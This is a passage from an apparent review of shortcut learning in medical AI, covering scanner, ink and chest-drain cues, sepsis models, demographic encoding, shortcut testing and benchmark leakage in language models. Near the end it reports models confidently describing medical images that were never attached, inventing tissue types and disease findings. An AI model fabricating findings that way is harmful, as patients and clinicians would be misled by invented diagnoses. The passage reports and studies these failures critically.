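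A scanner that is easy to recognise becomes a shortcut only if it also predicts the label. Bender and colleagues varied the correlation between scanner and disease, measured by a coefficient φ that runs from −1 to 1. If half the patients are ill and each scanner takes half the images, then

|φ| = |share of ill patients on scanner 1 − share of healthy people on scanner 1|

so a split of 75% to 25% gives 0.5. Networks trained at that strength did well while the correlation lasted and steadily worse as it weakened and reversed. They tended to call people imaged on one scanner ill and people imaged on the other healthy. The bias was already visible at 0.25, which in the same example is a split of 62.5% to 37.5%. Small studies could easily reach that by accident. At a perfect correlation, the networks predicted from the scanner alone.

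With no correlation in training, the networks did about equally well on both scanners, although their early layers still contained plenty of information about which scanner had taken the image. The networks clearly encoded this information but relied on it little. The result also suggests that balanced recruitment protects better than image correction, at least here. The two scanners were different versions of the scanner model, so differences between identical machines may be smaller.

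Won and colleagues found a similar effect in more tightly controlled experiments on breast MRI. Besides testing the scanner's field strength, they arranged the images so that those with tumours were all one way up and those without were the other. Accuracy was 100% on validation images arranged the same way and 52% on randomly chosen patients. They repeated the field-strength and orientation experiments ten times with different patients and got the same pattern each time. As with ethnicity, the loss of accuracy was much smaller when they tied the label to the type of surgery planned for the patient. Accuracy on randomly chosen patients was still 74% to 77%.

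Digital pathology models read scanned slides of tissue, and differences in how laboratories cut, stain and scan the tissue can reveal where a slide came from. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) showed that networks could recognise which hospital had submitted a slide to a large US cancer collection, even after standard colour correction. When the researchers put all of each hospital's slides in either the training or the test data, accuracy fell for several traits that earlier models had seemed to predict.

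Larger models still have this problem. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten models that are pre-trained on huge numbers of slides and that developers adapt to particular tasks. They checked whether the slides that a model treated as most similar shared a tissue type or a hospital. Biology outweighed the hospital in only one of the ten models, and then only slightly. This test again measures what the models encode, and a carefully trained classifier might ignore the hospital. But *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for finding shortcuts in medical images, warns that a cue stored in a pre-trained model can spread to many tasks built on it.

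Pathology models can also confuse one biological trait with another. Many are built to predict a gene mutation from the appearance of tissue, which would save a laboratory test. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2024) found in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* that a model's accuracy for one mutation often depended on the tumour's other alterations. Mutations tend to occur together, so the model may be detecting an accompanying trait or a generally aggressive tumour. Such a cue could remain predictive at a second hospital and still mislead a doctor choosing a drug for that specific mutation.

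### Ink, drains and view markers

Doctors also leave cues, such as the surgical ink that the skin-cancer model relied on. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested that model, a commercially available network, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet ink on the surrounding skin.

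| Image | Harmless moles wrongly flagged | Melanomas found |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 17 of 107 | 22 of 23 |
| Ink | 58 of 107 | 23 of 23 |
| Ink, with the image cropped to the mole | 3 of 107 | 23 of 23 |

The moles were the same and only the ink changed, so this is direct evidence that the model relied on the ink. The extra false alarms would lead to unnecessary surgery. Cropping worked well here because the ink was outside the mole, whereas the features that identify a hospital can be spread across a whole X-ray.

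The equivalent cue for a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let out the trapped air. In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues reported an overall AUC of 0.87 for detecting pneumothorax in NIH images. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

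*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with a network trained on 24,000 images from CheXpert, another large public collection. Two students learned to recognise drains and labelled test images by hand. Each test used the same healthy comparison images.

| Pneumothorax images in the test | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on NIH images |
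|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The advantage from drains grew from 8 points at the first hospital to about 15 at the second. On an external test with the usual mix of patients, the model would have scored 0.74, which would have hidden its poor result for patients without drains, the ones still waiting for a diagnosis.

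These comparisons are weaker evidence than the ink experiment. Doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see, so part of the gap may reflect the size of the collapse rather than the tube. Digitally adding and removing drains in the same images would show how much. Whatever the result, a model that had learned to look for drains might, as Zech and colleagues noted, clear emergency patients because nobody had treated them yet. They suggested that portable scanners could similarly mislead a pneumonia model, since hospitals use them for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

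Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues noted from preliminary results that text on mammograms can also act as a cue. The text names the view, such as the imaging angle. One breast-cancer model's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.682 when researchers removed the images that contained text, possibly because clinics take different or additional views once something looks suspicious, so the text records part of an earlier judgement. But the remaining images may have differed in other ways, so the drop alone does not prove that the model used the text.

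### Clinicians' decisions in patient records

A doctor's decision can appear in a medical image as a stray object. Patient records consist largely of such decisions, because a test result exists only if somebody ordered the test. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how much the ordering of a test reveals. They used data on 272 common laboratory tests and 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to study what predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later.

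For 233 of the 272 tests, whether someone had ordered the test was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests where timing and results could be compared, the timing (time of day, day of the week and interval between repeated tests) predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

A doctor who orders blood tests at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient, while a test on a weekday morning may be routine. The time of the order therefore reflects things the doctor saw, some of which may appear nowhere else in the record.

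The timing is a spurious cue in the sense that it has no medical bearing on survival, since moving a blood test from night to morning would not make anyone healthier. It still carries information, and a hospital that only wants to forecast deaths under its present routines could reasonably use it. But if the hospital began testing the blood of every patient on a ward overnight, the time of the test would stop indicating clinicians' concern, and a model that relied on it would overestimate many patients' risk. The kidney-injury networks in the previous section showed this weakness when their performance changed after researchers shifted the recorded time of day.

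Treatments are an even more direct cue, and in a model meant to warn of a disease they are a form of leakage. Removing drug orders from the input would only partly help, because a doctor who suspects an infection also orders blood cultures, checks vital signs more often and may move the patient to another ward.

### Sepsis models before and after doctors act

Sepsis models provide the clearest test of this problem. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic record systems, sold hospitals a model that repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from data in the record, including doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

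In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of them with sepsis. Counting only scores from before the onset of sepsis, they found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

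Epic replied that the analysis did not account for the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. Tuning the threshold would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it could not improve the AUC, which covers every threshold. Retraining the model on local data could improve the AUC.

The onset of sepsis is still a lenient cut-off, because doctors often suspect sepsis and begin treatment before a patient meets the formal criteria. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore set an earlier one in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They counted doctors as having begun to act once a patient received antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood of very ill patients.

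| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores before doctors had begun to act | 0.47 |

On the second measure, the model did no better than guessing. Its predictive ability before the formal onset came from the hours after doctors had begun to act, when a warning could add little.

This does not prove that the model relied on antibiotic orders, because patients with sepsis also get sicker over those hours, and their temperature and blood pressure would become more informative even if the model ignored every order. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to delete the orders from the same records and see how the scores changed. Whichever explanation is right, the restricted AUC matters more to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

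Epic has since changed the model. In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that a new version relied less on antibiotic orders, used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and was meant to be trained on each hospital's own data before use. These changes address the main criticisms, and the Michigan results, from stays up to 2020, apply to the earlier version. But a model trained on one hospital's data can learn that hospital's ordering habits more closely. A hospital that adopts the new version would need to repeat the restricted test on its own patients, and again when its routines change.

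## Race, sex and age as cues in medical images

Medical images contain cues from patients' bodies as well as from hospital equipment. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from sources not used in training. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients on chest CT scans and mammograms. Radiologists know of no feature in these images that would let them identify a patient's race.

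The researchers could not work out what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. Networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Heart ultrasound seems different. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos at new institutions, but that race predictions were less accurate, transferred poorly and probably came from other traits that differ between racial populations.

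Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often networks label ill patients "no finding". In MIMIC, a large collection from a Boston hospital, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. In the NIH images, it was higher for men and for patients over 80, although few of the test images came from people that old. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found similar gaps in newer models, including a difference of around 20% in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

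### Why neither result proves reliance

Together, the two results do not show that networks recognise a patient's race and diagnose accordingly. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, described this as something models may do. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to do it, while acknowledging that their own study had established no new disparities. Neither study changed how strongly a network encoded race and then checked whether its diagnoses changed.

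Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explained why encoding is not enough. A network's last layer computes a diagnosis as a weighted sum of internal features, and the same features can support a different sum that predicts race. Suppose there are two features, u and v, which vary independently and by the same amount, and

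disease score = u + v

race score = u − v

Training a new last layer on these features can recover the race score. But the disease score is uncorrelated with the race score, so it contains no linear information about race.

Unequal error rates also do not prove that a network uses race as a cue, because a network with no access to race could still miss more disease in one population if that population's diseases were harder to see. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their networks missed were less likely than other ill patients to have pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. In the MIMIC dataset, effusion appears in 16% of Black patients' images and 27% of White patients' images, so a network with no access to race might well miss a larger share of ill Black patients. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data to even out differences such as age and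 disease prevalence, part, but not all, of the gap between racial populations disappeared.

The labels may also contribute to the gap. They came from software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every population. The reports themselves may reflect radiologists' tendency to underdiagnose some patients.

### Should a model use age, sex or race at all?

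With a hospital's X-ray marker, any reliance is a fault. Age and sex are harder because they can be real risk factors.

One position is that developers should remove such attributes from a model's features. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, provide some evidence for it. They took chest X-ray features from a pre-trained medical model, BiomedCLIP, and erased the information about age, sex and race that a linear classifier could use. Underdiagnosis had been 16.7 percentage points higher in patients under 40 than in the largest age band. Erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points and lowered AUC by about 0.02. With a second model, RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. After the erasure, a more flexible classifier could still recover a good deal of age information from RAD-DINO's features, but little from BiomedCLIP's. The gap shrank more where the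 erasure was more complete, as expected if the models relied on age, but this pattern comes from only two models.

At least with BiomedCLIP, the erasure raised underdiagnosis in patients over 80 from 2.7 points below the reference rate to 3.5 points above it. Debiasing can also help the population that was already better off. AuntMinnieEurope reported in 2026 that combining sex-balanced sampling with adversarial training, which penalises a network for encoding sex, improved a pneumonia model's sensitivity more in men than in women. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) discusses how a model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another.

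The other position is that a model should use an attribute when it is relevant to the disease. Breast cancer is much more common in women, and a model that ignored this would be less accurate. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, along with melanoma, which is more common in people with lighter skin. They also point out that a model that uses these attributes may miss breast cancer in men and melanoma in dark-skinned people, because such cases are unusual.

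Using age correctly can still create a fairness gap. Suppose a disease affects 1% of younger patients and 10% of older ones, and a certain shadow on the X-ray is ten times as common in ill patients as in well ones at any age. A patient with the shadow then has a 9% chance of being ill if young and a 53% chance if old. Both figures are correct, but a hospital that treats patients only when their risk is above 50% will treat the older patients with the shadow and none of the younger ones.

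Race differs from age in this respect. Gichoya and colleagues treat it as a social category, and Brown and colleagues argue that any use of an attribute is likely to be a shortcut if the attribute is a social construct or has no known link to the disease. Assuming that a model's use of race is a shortcut seems a reasonable default for chest X-rays. Removing racial information from the images may not be feasible, though, because Gichoya and colleagues found it spread across the whole image and could not isolate it.

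### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues wanted a test that would work even for an attribute with a real link to the disease. They counted an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it changed a model's fairness without considerably improving its performance, and left the user to define "considerably". Their main experiment examined age as the attribute in a network that detects pleural effusion on NIH chest X-rays.

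1. Add a second output to the network, which predicts the patient's age from the same internal features as the diagnosis.
2. Multiply the gradient from the age output by a chosen factor before it reaches the shared features. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, a negative one makes them encode it less, and zero gives the ordinary model.
3. Train models with 25 different factors, five times each, for a total of 125.
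4. Freeze each model's features and train a fresh linear output to predict age from them. The smaller its average error, the more strongly the model encodes age. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age got down to 6.4.
5. Measure how unfair each model is, and check whether unfairness changes with encoding across the 125 models.

The measure of unfairness in the last step is called separation. The researchers fitted one logistic curve for how the chance of a positive prediction changes with age among ill patients, and another among well patients. With b_ill and b_well as the slopes per year of age,

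s = (|b_ill| + |b_well|) / 2

disparity per decade = e^(10s) − 1

An s of 0.01 means that the odds of a positive prediction change by 10.5% per decade, though Brown and colleagues describe this as a change in performance.

The researchers then ran the test on the original data and on two altered versions. For the biased version, they dropped some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they roughly matched the ages of patients with and without effusion. A negative rank correlation indicates a shortcut, because it means that models with a larger age error, which encode age less, tend to be fairer.

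| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | AUC of the ordinary model | Rank correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The test responded correctly to a bias that the researchers had created. The model trained on the biased data was the least fair but had the highest AUC, so a developer who compared only AUCs would have preferred it. Balancing the ages in the data improved fairness without lowering the AUC.

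The result on the original data is less clear, because the correlation was weak and the models that encoded less information about age were slightly fairer but also less accurate. Whether this is a shortcut under Brown and colleagues' definition depends on how large a loss of accuracy counts as considerable.

The experiment also shows that how well a model encodes age reveals little about how much it relies on age. Among models with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average disparity per decade of age was 1.6% for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

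Brown and colleagues next tested race in models that detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert X-rays, using only Black and White patients. They measured how strongly each model encoded race by the AUC for predicting it, so a positive correlation between encoding and unfairness indicates a shortcut. The correlation was 0.469. Some of the models were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so relying on race did not improve accuracy, which makes this a good case for removing the shortcut.

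Unlike the effusion results, the acne results did not show a clear shortcut. In the data for a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model encoded age strongly and missed acne much more often in older patients. Its separation was 0.058 to 0.076, worse than the 0.038 of the biased effusion models. But changing how strongly the model encoded age did not reliably change its fairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075). This correlation is not far from the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, so the test may have missed a weak shortcut, though a weak shortcut would not explain such a large gap between age groups. Acne may look different in older patients, or the training data may have included too few of them, and removing age from the features would fix neither problem.

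Shortcut testing detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. It requires that patients' attributes be recorded and that each group have enough patients to measure fairness reliably. It also requires retraining the model many times, which a hospital that has bought a finished product usually cannot do.

### Encoding and reliance in newer models

More recent work has mostly studied large pre-trained models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, examined 24 patient attributes in six such models on MIMIC. They removed the linearly encoded information about one attribute at a time, retrained a simple classifier for each of ten X-ray findings, and measured how much its AUC fell.

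| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average AUC lost after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The strength of the correlation between an attribute and a finding explained about half the variation in these losses. How strongly the models encoded the attribute predicted the losses much less well. The gap in AUC between racial populations averaged 0.069, dozens of times the loss from removing race, so linear reliance on race accounts for little of that gap. Non-linear reliance remains possible, since a small neural network could still predict race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91.

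Kim and colleagues also removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together, and the AUC gaps between age bands did not narrow. This seems to conflict with Askari and Golnari's result, probably because the two studies used different measures. AUC depends on how a model ranks patients within each age band. If a model lowers every young patient's disease score by the same amount, their ranking stays the same but more of those who are ill fall below the threshold for a diagnosis. Erasing age could therefore reduce underdiagnosis without changing the AUC gaps. The studies also used different hospitals' images and different classifiers, so this is only a likely explanation.

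When removing a cue such as age makes a model less accurate, the model may have used that cue as a shortcut, or the removal may also have taken out genuine signs of disease. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, removed age and sex from the features of pre-trained models for retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and disease detection became worse in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest loss, 0.09 in AUC, was for glaucoma in a dataset of 420 eyes. The classifier may have used age because the glaucoma patients were older. But glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so removing age may also have removed part of a genuine sign.

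To separate these explanations, Sharma paired each ill patient with a healthy one of nearly the same age, and also of the same sex where there were enough patients. Within the pairs, age no longer predicted the disease, so only the second explanation could still produce a loss. The loss for glaucoma disappeared, and the remaining loss did not exceed 0.005, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect, in any of the 12 combinations. Sharma concluded that all 12 were shortcuts.

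That conclusion is a little too strong, because the matched test could easily miss a modest overlap between disease and ageing. When Sharma artificially made diseased eyes look older to a model, removing age and sex lowered AUC by 0.125 on all patients but by only 0.007 in the matched test. Matching also removes every link between age and disease, including the real increase in glaucoma with age. The test therefore cannot distinguish a classifier that uses this increase correctly from one that exploits a quirk of the data, such as the healthy volunteers being younger than the patients in the 420-eye dataset.

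Adapting a pre-trained model to a particular task can increase its dependence on age. When Sharma did this with the same glaucoma data, the AUC stayed close to 0.826, but the correlation between the glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On a larger dataset, where age was only weakly related to glaucoma, the correlation rose less, from 0.11 to 0.15.

Reliance on sex can also cause measurable harm in some settings, though its effect in Kim and colleagues' X-ray models was tiny. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025), Knopp, Bender and colleagues traced a sex bias to shortcut learning in networks that diagnose peripheral artery disease from photoacoustic images.

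In pathology, most of the evidence concerns whether tissue images encode demographic information. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients in the Mount Sinai system. The average AUC across organs for predicting demographics from the slides was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age band and 0.66 for race. Some of this signal came from differences in patients' diagnoses. When the researchers trained on sets of cases with similar diagnoses, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.87 for predicting sex from stomach tissue and from 0.79 to 0.73 for predicting race from skin.

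Chen and colleagues did not test whether diagnostic models use this information, but they cite an analysis of many cancers that found significant disparities by race, gender or age in 29.3% of diagnostic tasks. Having too few training samples from some populations may not be the only cause, because Healthcare in Europe described pathology models that sometimes did worse in one population even when sample sizes were comparable. The researchers explained that some cancers are more common in certain populations, so the models become better at diagnosing them there and have more difficulty where they are rare.

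## Textual cues in medical language models

In text, the spurious cue can be the wording of a question, the order of the answer options, a memorised exam item or a patient's writing style. These cues are harder to trace than a hospital's X-ray marker. Zech and colleagues had their training images, so they could count how many pneumonia cases came from each hospital. A language model is pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, which nobody has fully inspected for correlations.

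García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, cite earlier work in which models answered multiple-choice questions better than chance when they saw only the options. They also cite studies that searched training data for test questions and reported rates of up to about 92%. Scores fell when researchers reworded the questions.

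Some textual cues are legitimate clinical evidence. If a question mentions that a patient is 70, smokes and has lost weight, lung cancer becomes more likely before anyone looks at the X-ray. A model that answers correctly without the image may be using such evidence rather than a spurious cue.

### Answering without the image

In 2025, researchers selected 175 questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* collection that they judged unanswerable without the accompanying image. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the images and 37.71% without them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5 in both conditions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, as a doctor would want.

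The researchers then changed the answer options while keeping the correct one:

| Change to the options | GPT-5 with image | GPT-5 without image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options shuffled | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| One wrong option replaced | 69.7% | 33.1% |
| Two wrong options replaced | 73.7% | 29.2% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 20.0% |

When GPT-5 had no image, it answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly after shuffling, so the original order may have helped a little. Shuffling did not lower its accuracy when it had the image.

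The results for replaced options are more informative. Without the image, GPT-5 did no better than guessing once all four wrong options were replaced, so the useful cues were apparently in the original wrong options. If the model had simply memorised the correct answers, replacing the wrong options should have made much less difference. With the image, GPT-5 improved to 90.9%, presumably because the image made the new options easy to rule out. This is evidence in the model's favour, since it had to use the image to rule them out that way.

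In another test, the researchers replaced the image with one that supported a different option and left the text unchanged. A model that relied on the image should have switched to that option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. GPT-5 therefore seems to have followed the new image about half the time, which is far above chance but much too low for a model that reads scans.

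### What the benchmarks measure

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical. They tested four models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with images.

That measure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it gives models credit for guessing. On one of the medical benchmarks every question has a yes-or-no answer, so a model that scored 80% with images and flipped a coin without them would "keep" 62.5% of its accuracy. A fairer measure subtracts chance from both scores:

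share kept = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without. It therefore kept 67% of its accuracy without images by the original measure, or about 52% after subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores. Even the lower figure is high for a test of whether models can interpret medical images.

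ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public questions without the images. On held-out test questions, it outperformed every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have included the questions.

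The result shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without access to the X-rays. It does not show that the small model is better than a radiologist at anything a hospital needs. The model had learned the benchmark's patterns from 100,000 of its questions, which the radiologists had presumably not studied beforehand.

Benchmark designers often look for questions whose text reveals the answer. They tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, but this check can miss many of those questions. GPT-5.1 usually scored higher when Asadi and colleagues removed the image without telling it than when they asked it to guess. They suggest that a model that behaves as if an image were present uses patterns it doesn't use when guessing, but they did not examine its internal workings. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images also rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that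 it had learned the benchmark's patterns, or some of its questions, in training.

### A cleaned benchmark

Asadi and colleagues proposed a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on questions that they cannot answer from the text:

1. Give every candidate model the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answers correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set, and remove the questions that it answers correctly too.
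4. Test all the candidates on the remaining questions, with images.

They applied the procedure, without the optional step, to three models and three benchmarks. It removed about three quarters of the questions each time.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
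| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The cleaned scores can misrepresent the models' ability to interpret images. The cleaning procedure removes some questions that models answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and the procedure would remove all of those. It also keeps questions whose text pointed every model to a wrong answer, which probably helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned microscopy questions, below what guessing would give.

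Asadi and colleagues accept that the scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Even these comparisons are rough, since two models that swapped places on the cleaned medical benchmark were only two percentage points apart on 514 questions.

### When an image goes missing in use

Removing images tests a benchmark more than a model's behaviour in a clinic, where an image is usually available. A model might answer from the text when it has no image and still analyse an X-ray carefully when given one. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. The swapped-image test is more relevant to clinical use, and its results were mixed.

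*Position*, a 2026 conference paper on clinical AI, argues that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but never to justify deployment. It points out that many systems with strong accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while some with modest benchmark results have helped patients.

The image-removal results apply directly to real use in one situation, when an upload fails. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that they never supplied. The models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with supporting detail. When the researchers added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models confidently described missing images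 90% to 100% of the time.

The invented findings also tended to indicate disease. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from nonexistent images often included heart attacks and melanomas, although the prompt in that experiment falsely stated that an image was attached. Models detected missing images more often through consumer chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that hospital software would use. Hospitals can guard against this failure by using ordinary software to check that the image arrived.

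### Gender, tone and format

A patient's message contains cues that should rarely affect the advice. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite patient cases with the gender swapped or removed, or with a more hesitant or more colourful tone. They turned other cases into simulated doctor-patient conversations, and then into summaries of these. For each of the resulting 800 texts, four models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, and 36 medical students decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed resources such as a test or a referral.

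The researchers concluded that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students. They based this on mutual information, which measures how much a decision on the original case reveals about the decision on the altered one:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where a and b are the two yes-or-no decisions. A higher value is supposed to mean more stable decisions.

Mutual information is a poor measure here because it is low whenever nearly all the answers are the same, and the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended resources. A model that answers yes to 98% of cases and never changes an answer has a mutual information of 0.10 (using natural logarithms). A student who answers yes to half the cases and changes one decision in ten scores 0.37, even though the model is more stable. This comparison is therefore weak evidence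 that gender and tone affected the models more, although they may well have.

Changing the format, by contrast, affected the students more than the models. The students recommended managing at home over 30% more often after reading summaries than after reading the original cases, and recommended resources about 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. If the summaries had dropped important symptoms, as Gourabathina and colleagues think possible, the students were responding sensibly to what they had read, and the models' stability is not much of a strength. In that case, a hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' messages could change its doctors' decisions without anyone noticing.

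In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put a sentence stating a patient's race, sex and age in front of 150 US medical exam questions and compared the answers with those given without it. Across six models, most of them small, 20.3% of answers differed. That figure overstates the effect of race and sex, because the stated age, 45 by default, could contradict the case (one concerned a newborn), and because some answers would have changed if the researchers had asked the same question again.

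### Inferring drug use from alcohol and smoking

Hospitals also use language models to extract facts from notes, and an error at that stage can end up in a patient's record. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked models to determine from social history notes whether each patient currently used drugs, had used them in the past, or had no recorded use. The main measure was the false positive rate, with current or past use counted as positive.

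Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, had a false positive rate for drug use of 66.2% when the note recorded that the patient drank and 28.8% when it did not. For smoking, the rates were 61.1% and 29.8%. People who drink or smoke are more likely to use drugs, so the pretraining text probably contains the same correlation. The cue is still spurious for this task, which was to report what the note stated.

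To test whether the model relied on mentions of alcohol, the researchers deleted them. The false positive rate for drinkers fell from 66.2% to 55.2%, so the model did rely on those words, but they accounted for only 11 percentage points of the 37-point gap between drinkers and other patients. Something else in drinkers' notes, perhaps other details of their lives, must account for most of the gap.

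The researchers also tried to reduce the errors:

| Model and method | False positive rate, drinkers | False positive rate, others |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% |
| The same, with three worked examples | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| The same, with a warning not to infer one habit from another | 40.7% | 5.4% |
| The same, told to reason step by step | 33.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions only | 73.1% | 37.4% |
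| The same, after further training on hospital notes | 32.4% | 12.2% |

Each method helped, but even the best left about a third of these drinkers wrongly labelled as drug users. A later section covers methods that steer a clinical text classifier from the inside.

Sakib and colleagues also reported more false positives for men than for women. Among drinkers, Llama-3.1-70B's false positive rate was 71.2% for men and 53.7% for women, but the percentages imply only 41 women, so chance could explain part of that gap. The shortcut is common, but its form depends on the model. For Qwen-72B, another open model, the rate was higher for women, and it was about 53% for both smokers and non-smokers.

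### Misleading context

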